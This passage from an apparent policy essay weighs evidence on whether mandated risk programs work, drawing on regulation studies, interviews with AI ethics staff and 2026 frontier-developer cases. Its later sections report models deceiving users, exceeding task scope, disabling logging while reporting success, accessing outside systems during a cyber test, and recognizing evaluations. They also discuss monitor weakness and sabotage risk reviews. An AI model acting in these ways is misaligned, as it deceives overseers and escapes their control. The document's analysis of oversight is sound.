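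Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used differences between states to study just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants that were required to plan reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, give the difference as nearly 60,000 pounds. Bennear's study is closer to the AI case than the certification studies are, because the plants did not volunteer. It also shows that requiring plants to plan can change their operations even if they are not required to follow the plan. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which covers state programs and a 1990 federal law, also found strong evidence that pollution-prevention programs can affect toxic releases.

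But Bennear's pollution figures come from the plants, which report a chemical only if they use more than a set amount. A plant that drops just below the limit can stop reporting, so its remaining pollution disappears from the data. In *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a project report to the US Environmental Protection Agency, Stavins and Miller estimate that these limits could account for up to 40 percent of the apparent decline in pollution in Massachusetts. This estimate does not apply directly to Bennear's comparison, but the same problem could inflate the measured benefit of planning laws if those laws gave plants an extra reason to stay below the limit.

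Coglianese and Nash also describe three studies of other environmental programs, with mixed results. Factories that adopted environmental management systems because their customers demanded it reported gains in energy use, recycling and spills, but not in other areas. Metal finishers in a voluntary federal program had made many of their improvements before it began. Water quality in Boston's Charles River improved after the government set public goals, but inspections and enforcement played a major part. Coglianese and Nash concluded that management-based strategies deserve more use but are too unreliable to be the main form of environmental protection. Several experts at the conference behind their article doubted that planning alone would persuade companies to make large investments. It probably wouldn't persuade an AI developer to accept a costly delay to a model either.

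A finding has more direct consequences under food-safety law. Under Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a food company identifies each step where it can control a danger, sets a limit for that step and monitors it. At a juice plant, the limit might be the lowest temperature that reliably kills bacteria. If a batch misses the limit, the company must find the cause, correct it and keep any unsafe product off the market. Under an AI framework with the same structure, a developer would specify in advance which test result stops a release.

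Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, compared changes in illness from 1998 to 2008 and estimated that mandatory plans for juice prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year. Because the study measured illness directly, it is good evidence that required planning can reduce harm as well as produce records.

The early evidence on meat is harder to interpret. In 2000 and 2001 the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations of the HACCP rules at 44, usually because the company had not analyzed its hazards completely. The department's inspectors at every plant could check only whether the company followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. Officials in the department's two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review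 all the plans. Yet after the rules took effect, the share of samples with Salmonella fell by about 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product.

Coglianese and Lazer, who report these figures, note that nobody had controlled for other causes, so the figures don't establish that even badly designed plans work. The department had also introduced Salmonella limits and its own testing alongside the plans, which gave companies a separate reason to reduce contamination. The plans may have helped companies meet the limits, but the limits may also have caused much of the reduction. AI regulators have no equivalent test that would show whether a developer's plan had made its models less likely to cause a catastrophe.

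### Companies that announced programs and did not carry them out

Outcome studies can show that a program failed without showing why. A few researchers have measured decoupling directly by comparing the policies companies adopted with what the companies did.

Share buybacks are an unusually clear case of whether companies do what they announce, because later spending shows whether they bought the shares. In *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), the management researchers James Westphal and Edward Zajac found that some large US companies announced buyback programs and then did not carry them out. This was more common where top executives had power over the board. It was also more common where a company had done it before or had ties to others that had, which suggests that executives learn they can get away with it. Outsiders could check a developer's promise of compute for safety research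 in the same way, but only if the developer published how much it used.

Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann studied ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management systems, in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011). They found that certified facilities differed in how well they followed the standard in daily work, and that those that followed it well had better environmental performance than the rest. A study that treats all certified facilities alike would average the two groups together, which may help explain why certification has modest average effects and why some companies in small studies show none.

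The strongest evidence on assigning responsibility for results comes from workplace diversity programs. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, a 2006 study by the sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, examined how these programs related to the race and sex of managers at 708 private US workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Diversity training and diversity evaluations of managers were the least effective at increasing the share of white women, Black women and Black men in management. Mentoring and networking programs had modest effects. The broadest gains followed when employers made someone responsible for results, through affirmative action plans, diversity committees or dedicated staff. Training, evaluations, mentoring and networking also worked better at those workplaces.

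The study did not randomly assign programs to employers, and an employer that appoints a diversity manager may already care more about diversity. The comparison is still useful for AI because all the programs had the same goal and researchers could count who became a manager. It suggests that training all engineers in AI risk may change a developer less than making a named executive responsible for unresolved test failures. That executive would also need the power to delay a release or move researchers onto the problem, because otherwise they could be blamed for the failures but do little to fix them.

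Making specific people responsible may also have mattered in the safety programs. NOSA's system required so much documentation that companies usually employed a full-time safety officer who reported to the site manager or the chief executive. Massachusetts required a qualified planner to certify each plan. But neither Hedlund nor Bennear tested how much of the improvement came from these people, so the evidence for this explanation comes mainly from the diversity study.

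### Counting injuries and counting catastrophes

Researchers found the clearest benefits where harm was frequent and countable, as with injuries, juice-related illness and pounds of chemicals. Studies are also more likely to detect an effect when harm is frequent, so this pattern does not prove that programs work better against frequent harms. But frequent harms do help companies improve, because a factory that changes a procedure can see within months whether fewer people are hurt. An AI developer may never learn whether a safeguard would have stopped a catastrophe.

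Evidence of a program's effect weakens quickly as events become rarer, as the South African figures illustrate. Chance alone typically moves the number of independent events by about the square root of the expected number. With 419 expected disabilities, that is about 20, so a program that prevented a fifth of them, or about 84, would stand out clearly. With 37.6 expected deaths, it is about 6, so preventing a fifth of them, or between seven and eight, would be hard to distinguish from chance.

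AI catastrophes would be rarer still. As an illustration, if each of five developers had a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance that all five would get through ten years without one would be 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. If a good risk program halved each developer's annual risk, that chance would be 0.99^50, or about 61 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be only about 1.7 times as likely with the program as without it. Regulators could learn little from such a record about whether the program worked, and clearer evidence might come only after a catastrophe.

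Regulators could count smaller failures instead, such as the number of times a model switches off its logging. But the rates of frequent and rare accidents do not always rise and fall together. Hedlund describes earlier research on South African mines with top safety ratings, where reported injuries fell while death rates stayed level. The researchers suspected that the rating system had encouraged mines to report fewer injuries. A government inquiry later found that very large disasters had continued at highly rated mines. A fall in reported AI incidents could also be due to underreporting, especially if a company's managers or auditors treated a low number as proof of safety.

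## Field studies and interviews inside organizations

A statistical study can show that injuries fell after certification without showing what anyone in the factory did differently. Researchers who interview staff and read internal records can trace a procedure from the people who wrote it to the people who used or ignored it. They can also learn who had the power to act on a problem, and why those people did or didn't. But they can't tell how often programs fail, because they study only a few organizations, usually ones that gave them access or had a disaster.

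### A ceremonial procedure that became real

András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) is a case study of a government agency in a post-Communist country. Under outside pressure, the agency adopted a budgeting procedure meant to allocate money by explicit calculation. The managers in charge had made their careers under Communism and disliked the approach. They went on setting budgets by their own judgment and used the official procedure to produce documents for outsiders.

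Producing those documents convincingly took skills the managers lacked, so the agency hired people who had them. The recruits believed in the method they were supposed to imitate. They were too few and too junior at first to change anything, but over the years their numbers grew and some reached senior posts. They then began to set budgets by the official procedure, which undermined the arrangement they had been hired to maintain.

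An AI law could work in the same way. A company that wants only a plausible safety framework still needs evaluators who can write one, and many of those who can care about the risks. But the agency's recruits stayed long enough to gain authority, and an AI developer may release many generations of models in that time. Tilcsik's case also concerns who controlled the budgets, and it doesn't show that the public was better off once calculation replaced judgment. If a required test misses the dangerous behavior, committed staff could make matters worse by giving the test more influence over releases.

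### Safety documents and the aircraft they described

In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe. The fuel and the pipe had been dangerously close together for decades.

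In the years before the accident, the Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up a safety case for the Ministry of Defence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Preparing it should have exposed the danger, but Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified", while giving the ministry's project team the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported signing off the work without having read BAE's reports.

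Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who thought they already knew the answer treated the analysis as paperwork. Staff at an AI developer could make the same mistake if, after ten models had caused no catastrophe, they wrote the eleventh assessment to confirm what everyone expected. QinetiQ's outside check was formally in place, but it failed too. Illinois's auditors could repeat QinetiQ's error if they confirmed that an assessment was complete but did not examine the tests behind it.

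The ministry set up a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in 2010. Haddon-Cave also wanted safety cases to be shorter and easier for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft to understand. He wanted them renamed "risk cases" because the old name encouraged authors to argue for a conclusion they had already reached.

Boeing had a formal safety management system, but a panel of outside experts found problems with how employees understood and trusted it. Congress had required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to convene the panel after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of company documents, drew on over 250 interviews and published 27 findings in February 2024. It found that the system's procedures were complicated and kept changing, and that many employees did not understand their role in the system. It also described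 a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees on safety culture.

The panel examined the Boeing engineers who check designs on the FAA's behalf. A reorganization had given them more independence from the managers whose projects they reviewed, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide whom the company furloughs first. Two days after the report, the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for fixing its safety and quality problems. The FAA was responding both to the report and to an accident that January, when a door panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight.

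Boeing's experience suggests that employees will report few problems through a complaint channel like the one California requires if they think using it could cost them a raise. But disasters are a biased source of cases, because nobody holds an inquiry into a company with equally poor paperwork whose aircraft happen not to crash, or into one where a routine required review caught the fault in time.

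### Ethics staff and the decision to launch

Around 2018, large technology companies began hiring people to work on AI ethics, later often called responsible AI. These employees mostly tried to stop products from discriminating, exposing private data or producing decisions that nobody could explain. Two sets of interviews from 2022 and 2023, before any of the state AI laws, record how much influence these workers had.

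For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at companies with thousands of employees. The researchers had contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 engineers, managers and researchers who had worked on AI ethics at eight US companies.

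Hardly anyone opposed the ethics staff openly. Colleagues on product teams said they wanted to help, but then said there was no time before the launch. A former engineer told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a product. The researchers also interviewed a director whose part of the company had been repeatedly criticized by academics for racial bias in its algorithms. The director had never consulted the company's fairness team and said that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed.

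An applied scientist described a blunter case to Ahlawat and colleagues. The scientist's team joined a high-priority project three months before launch and was told to do its best, but also warned that "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure, and it could have truthfully told an inspector that the ethics team had reviewed the product.

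Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. The conflict starts only once there is a result to act on, because fixing a product's bias might delay its launch and measuring it does not. One team got a fairness measure built into the software that its company used to test product changes, then found that engineers could ignore the number.

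Many of the interviewees did not know how product teams had used their findings. Some were content with this because they saw themselves as providers of information and thought product managers should make the final decision. Evaluators in an AI risk program may likewise be able to describe every test in detail without knowing whether it affected training or release, so interviewing them may not be enough to judge the program.

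Timing also limited the fixes the ethics staff could recommend. Product teams often came to them after training the model, when collecting better data would have meant starting again. One interviewee had learned to recommend only repairs that were still possible at that stage. The AI laws could create the same problem if developers do most of their required testing just before release. Evaluators could then ask for a filter or a delay, but would have little chance of changing how the company trained the model.

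### Programs with some power

Some companies in the 2023 interviews had gone further, setting several checkpoints before release and naming people who had to approve each stage. Interviewees said senior leaders read the documents closely, asked how teams had chosen their evaluation criteria, and questioned data that looked cherry-picked. Ethics staff could insist on essential changes before a launch and schedule changes that would take longer for a later version.

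One such procedure began as voluntary, and an interviewee recalled "banging on virtual doors" to persuade product teams to take part. The ethics staff improved the process while it was optional, product teams got used to it, and leaders later made it compulsory. Something similar happened at Tilcsik's agency, except that here the ethics staff needed powerful allies and did not become powerful themselves. Executives' support could also decide disputes between ethics and product teams about launches.

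That dependence on executives made the programs fragile. Several people lost their jobs before or after Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed them. One company laid off a senior ethics employee, and a volunteer was informally asked to continue part of the work. Frequent reorganizations also weakened programs at the companies Ali and colleagues studied. An intern at one of them had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects earlier staff had already tried. Ethics staff had no authority, so they relied on personal relationships with product teams, and each reorganization could end those relationships.

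A legal duty could give such staff more security, since a company that must test its models cannot easily dismiss everyone who knows how to test them. It wouldn't protect researchers doing exploratory work that doesn't appear in any filing.

### The risk of bringing bad news

Ethics staff also worried about what would happen to them if they objected. One interviewee had started a company's AI ethics work and then left. They expected to have to act as a whistleblower if a serious problem surfaced close to a launch, with no protection and without the seniority to make such a decision. Another called it risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on". According to Ali and colleagues, employees from marginalized backgrounds often felt this pressure more strongly, partly because the harms under discussion affected people like them.

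The companies instead promoted employees for meeting launch dates and raising measures such as revenue or monthly users. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down, and never saw evidence that strong. Such a standard of proof always favors launching when the evidence is uncertain, and warnings about AI catastrophes will be more uncertain than warnings about engagement.

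Ethics staff adapted by rarely mentioning ethics. One told Ali and colleagues that they very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help make a better product. This often worked, because everyone wanted one. A company's records could therefore understate how much ethics staff achieved, since a change made for ethical reasons might appear as an ordinary quality improvement.

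California's anonymous channel and its rules on sharing disclosures with directors address part of this problem. But if only four people ran a test, managers can probably guess which of them complained about the result. Employees may need protection from being held back in their careers, the kind of retaliation that worried the Boeing panel, as much as from dismissal.

### Product managers say the decision lies higher up

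Ethics staff and engineers usually described product managers as the decision-makers. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) conducted 25 interviews with product managers and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs. The managers, however, tended to see themselves as "guardrails" who applied standards set above them, and thought the important ethical decisions belonged to senior leaders or specialist teams.

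One manager at a company with many layers of approval said they trusted that colleagues had already approved the AI tool as responsible. If engineers expect the product manager to catch a problem, and the product manager expects a specialist to have caught it, the problem can pass through every review without anyone examining it. This finding supports the concern about divided responsibility in Frimpong's inversion hypothesis. However, it comes from companies that mostly bought or adapted AI models and did not train the most capable ones.

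The survey also fits the expectation that companies adopt the cheap parts of a program first.

| Practice | Share of respondents who had done it |
|---|---|
| Considered and protected data privacy | 46.9% |
| Took training in responsible AI | 42.6% |
| Tested for fairness or bias | 30.0% |
| Audited generative AI tools | 25.4% |
| Tested a system by attacking it | 14.2% |
| None of the listed practices | 19.8% |

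Respondents who reported clear incentives for responsible behavior were more likely to have carried out audits and adversarial tests, in which people attack a system to find its flaws. The link with incentives was not statistically significant for protecting privacy or for documenting data and models. Smith and colleagues conclude that individuals can take on practices that need few resources on their own initiative, but that more demanding practices need funding and support from management. One interviewee explained that a manager might not push for the more demanding practices because promotions depended on shipping products, and a manager who stopped a product could miss a promotion.

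The paper reports that some practices were "up to fourteen times more likely" under the right conditions, but this figure is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference in likelihood. It comes from respondents whose companies had a policy on generative AI, for whom the odds ratio was 14.44. If 3 percent of people without such a policy had done adversarial testing, their odds would be 3 to 97. Multiplying those odds by 14.44 gives a likelihood of about 31 percent, or ten times the original. The exaggeration grows when a practice is more common. For training in responsible AI, the odds ratio for companies with written principles is 7.06. If 25 percent of people at other companies had taken the training, the ratio implies about 70 percent at companies with principles, which is less than three times as many.

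Neither figure shows that the policy or the principles caused the practice. A company may write a policy and attack its own systems because it takes AI risks seriously, and the same respondents reported both the policies or principles and the practices. Only about a fifth of them worked in information technology, manufacturing and retail were also well represented, and some just used chatbots in their daily work. Google funded the research. The interviews are more useful here than the percentages because they show how people who seem to have authority over a product can each believe that someone else is responsible.

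### What expected regulation changed

Conditions for responsible AI staff have improved since the earliest interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, a worried employee might test for bias after an informal conversation at work. From 2023 on, researchers increasingly found specialist jobs, regular testing procedures and review boards. At some companies, good documentation counted toward employees' performance goals.

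Regulation seems to have helped before anyone enforced it. Deng and colleagues found that the prospect of new rules often led companies to write internal policies, allocate resources and create professional roles. Staff who had struggled to get a budget on ethical grounds could tell executives that the company would need the work to operate legally. This affected the third of the four links, staff and compute, and suggests that a law can help safety staff even if its fines are small.

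Privacy offers the clearest precedent. European employees often said they knew about it because of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and privacy ranked first in all four studies that compared priorities across ethical topics. These findings don't show that privacy was better protected, however. Deng and colleagues also describe companies in finance, hiring and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied. Because of these laws, the companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement, but they rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it.

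Even companies with responsible AI jobs had shortages of time and expertise. More than 120 of the 161 studies mentioned that companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI development, and more than 120 found that people doing the work lacked expertise or training. Some staff feared that without enough time their reviews would become box-checking exercises. In one study, people ran every fairness measure in a software package, enough tests that an auditor might have been impressed, and used the results to argue that their model was fair without understanding which measures were appropriate.

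In their review, Deng and colleagues warn that these new roles and procedures could amount to "symbolic compliance", another name for decoupling. They draw on Edelman's work on employment law and the legal scholar Ari Waldman's work on privacy, and say that something similar may already be emerging in responsible AI. They recommend that laws require companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. Under such a law, a developer whose model disabled its logging would have to record what the training team changed in response, or why it changed nothing.

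Using regulation to justify a budget can also narrow the work. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff got results by framing their concerns as compliance, product quality or crisis prevention, and that companies rarely prioritized concerns that fit none of these. They called the outcome "minimum viable ethics". Under SB 53, an evaluator who studies cyberattacks could cite the statute when asking for more compute. A colleague with a concern that the law does not name would have a harder time, and might lose researchers to the cyberattack project.

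The claim about regulation rests on 161 studies, of which 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Only three observed people at work, and two ran controlled experiments. In an interview, an employee who received a larger budget may credit a coming law when a scandal or a demanding customer mattered more. How companies respond to an expected law also doesn't show what they will do once it takes effect and they learn how closely anyone will check. Executives who overestimated the danger of enforcement could cut the budget again.

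### Alignment staff at frontier developers

Most people in these studies worked on responsible AI in products such as social networks, hiring tools or business software, not on alignment research at a company training the most capable models. Deng and colleagues reviewed mostly studies of older kinds of machine learning. They write that researchers still need to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and that it is unclear whether the findings about expertise, documentation and accountability apply to those companies.

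Alignment staff may have an advantage over ethics teams because they often help train the model itself. A member of one ethics team told Ahlawat and colleagues that the team had managers, engineers and designers but no product, so it had to look for products to work on. If alignment researchers find that a model disables its logging, some of them can change the training data without first persuading another department. Offering to "make a better product" also works well for this kind of failure, because customers do not want an assistant that conceals what it did.

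The argument is weaker for a failure that customers would never notice, such as a model that behaves badly only in one rare situation. Fixing it could delay a launch and bring in no revenue. Ethics staff were in this position when they asked for more time. Alignment researchers face the same release dates, and being responsible for part of the training process does not give them a say in when it stops.

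Independent researchers will have trouble settling these questions. For the ethics interviews, it took more than 150 approaches to recruit 25 people across the industry. Alignment teams are smaller and easier to identify, and their members are just as likely to have signed nondisclosure agreements. The panel at Boeing got much further because Congress had ordered the review. A state office or an auditor with similar access could separately ask evaluators, training staff and executives what happened to the same test result, and compare their answers with the company's records.

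## The record of frontier AI developers so far

Few independent researchers have interviewed alignment staff at frontier developers, but company announcements, outside reviews and press reports record what happened after some important test results, mostly in 2026, the first year California's SB 53 was in effect. In each case the company may have been responding to the law, to its own voluntary policy or to commercial interest.

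### A slowed release and a paused training run

On August 7, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical cyberattack abilities in its next model, Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached this view after internal evaluations. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

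OpenAI's voluntary safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, includes a rating called "Critical." OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework requires safeguards for such a model during development, even if the company has no plans to release it.

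On August 18 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework and tightening network access and permissions across its research systems. The article puts the computing overhead of monitoring at 20 percent. OpenAI confirmed the critical cyber rating on September 1. Two days later it released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations and planned to give paying customers access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The strongest cyberattack abilities remained limited to a small group of trusted testers.

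Safety concerns thus affected a release, a training run and the use of compute. The framework also provides a route for reporting upward. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards to senior management, which has the formal power to approve or reject the recommendation, even when it calls for stronger safeguards. A board committee oversees the decision.

The voluntary framework deserves some of the credit, because OpenAI had written down in 2025 what a critical rating would require. But OpenAI was also dealing with an accident in which an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal test of cyberattack skills. Fortune (2026) describes a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, involving GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. A breach like that would give a company good reason to isolate its test systems even without a framework.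 SB 53 may have added some pressure, but OpenAI cited its voluntary policy to explain the rating.

Slowing down put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The expectation that developers would carry out only the least demanding parts of a program therefore looks too pessimistic here. The disadvantage was limited, though, because less than four weeks passed between OpenAI's first announcement and the model's initial release.

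### The model that OpenAI shelved

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model showed what the company considered high levels of deception, and it went beyond what users had asked without checking back for directions. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the authorized scope of a task and the other on reporting the actions it had taken.

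The case closely resembles the earlier example of a model that switches off its logging and reports that everything is fine. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), researchers raised concerns during internal testing and OpenAI canceled the release. So the second link (release decisions) and the fourth (upward reporting) both seem to have worked.

It is less clear that a formal program required this outcome. The version of OpenAI's framework in force in December 2025 covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' frameworks. That version did not list deception as a separate category. By September 2026 OpenAI had added an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of models like GPT-6 Astra. The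 decision was therefore most likely based on an internal safety standard rather than on SB 53, which sets no passing score for honesty.

Commercial judgment favored the same decision, because customers would have noticed this kind of failure. GPT-6 Astra had also been out for less than a month, so OpenAI still had a new model to sell. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The program would face a harder test if a model the company badly needed had a flaw that customers could not see.

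In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a wider effect, saying that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases. A company has little reason to invent delays that would disappoint customers, but it could describe an ordinary engineering delay as caution. To check whether the requirements caused the delays, someone would need the original release schedule and the reason for each change.

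Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not be making it. The objection is reasonable even if OpenAI chose well this time, because the same executives could choose differently when a rival is ahead.

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI also published on September 28, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would bring the risk program into training rather than leaving it to late reviews, which interviews with ethics staff suggested had little influence. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, though the Nimrod inquiry showed that even an aircraft's safety case can be poor.

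### Decisions that outsiders hear about

The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra because the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had canceled it, and the company then confirmed the story. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report publicly on models they never release. If a developer finds a problem and releases the model anyway, its published summary may omit that a researcher argued for a delay.

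This can distort any count of successes. For example, suppose that developers' tests uncover 20 serious problems in a year and executives delay a model because of five of them. All five delays become public, but only one of the 15 ignored problems leaks. Outsiders would know of six problems and calculate that executives had acted on 83 percent of them, when the true figure was 25 percent.

The public record can also be biased the other way, because it can miss problems that developers fix early. If researchers notice a model being deceptive halfway through training and correct it that week, people outside the company may never hear about it. That correction could be the best possible result for a risk program, but there would be no canceled launch for journalists to report.

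### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

In its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise that if a model reached a given level of ability, it would add a specified safeguard or pause. In February 2026 the company published version 3.0, which dropped the core commitment to pause development when it could not meet the safety thresholds. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher treats this as the most important of several retreats by AI companies. The essay draws on the work of the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks changes to such policies.

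Anthropic's staff gave two reasons. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, said the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure.

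Kaplan's commercial reason supports the case for a law that would bind every developer, since a developer loses less by pausing when its rivals must pause too. Karnofsky's reason also applies to a law. Coglianese and Lazer's arithmetic showed that a company may avoid looking for problems it would have to pay to fix, and a compulsory pause would be an expensive fix. Without that requirement, a company has less to lose from an honest finding, but it can also more easily do nothing about it.

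OpenAI's August decision to give Astra a critical rating, despite the burdensome duties that came with it, suggests that companies do not always give in to this pressure. One case cannot show how often companies would do the same, especially when OpenAI had just been involved in a breach.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and developers' claims about them, has had unusual access to Anthropic's own risk assessments. Anthropic first gave this access voluntarily. In October 2025 it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with an internal review and one by METR, as practice for obligations it might later add to its policy. The report concluded that the risk of models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible".

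Later reviews led to at least some rewriting. In March, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the second version. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. By May, METR (2026) again expected revisions to the public version.

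Anthropic revised its argument in response to the reviews, but this is a change to the documents and does not establish that anyone trained or monitored a model differently. To find out whether the criticism affected safety work, an auditor would have to look for new experiments, better monitoring or a changed decision.

The next report, published in August, was 186 pages long and covered February through July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis of the report for security specialists on the personal blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous content. The gap affected its assessment of known chemical and biological threats.

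That gap looks like policy-practice decoupling for at least part of the company's safeguards, because protection the company thought it had was incomplete for eleven months. The decoupling may not have been deliberate, but it still matters for a mandated program, because a report written during those months could have described the protection in good faith and been wrong.

*Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by Mowshowitz, lists other lapses that Anthropic disclosed. Anthropic trained directly on misaligned behavior during a production run, and in one instance unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. Models' written reasoning was also extensively exposed to pressure from grading. Under such pressure, a model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the reasoning less useful to staff who monitor it.

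The disclosures are evidence against the expectation that companies assessing themselves will report few serious problems until an outside event exposes them. They also show why a regulator should look beyond the final risk rating, since "low" can describe a company with few problems or one that has found several and judged them unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the same commentator judged the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

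### Low risk and limited abilities

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an assessment of the August report's argument about misalignment. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

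The reason for the low rating affects how long it will last. If a model cannot carry out a complicated attack, a company may be safe even with weak monitoring. Once a later model can, the company needs safeguards that work. Assuming the company will stay safe without them would be a mistake similar to the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway".

METR's criticism is closer to a charge of means-ends decoupling than to an accusation that nobody did the work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains a long argument, a description of the company's monitoring and a list of limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, Anthropic's own model. A company can do all this and still lack a method that would detect the danger. Whether current tests can detect it is a separate question, which experiments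 on models address.

Anthropic let Jurkovic and colleagues read its internal report, including examples that it withheld from the public. Those examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a reason to doubt programs that regulators assess mainly from redacted documents.

The terms of the review gave METR less independence than a public company's financial auditor has, since Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback during the publication review but changed no conclusions. METR described the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report. The review took place before Anthropic gave outside evaluators fuller access, so it provides little evidence of what a longer inspection would have found.

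### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Between its February and August reports, Anthropic revised another threshold in its policy, the point at which AI greatly accelerates AI research. In August it still judged the catastrophic risk from automated research to be low. According to the ai.rud.is commentary, however, the company was less confident in this rating because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Once every new model scores near the maximum, a test can't be used to measure how much the latest one has improved.

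In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with the August report that the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the policy's early-warning threshold, and found that the report understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research.

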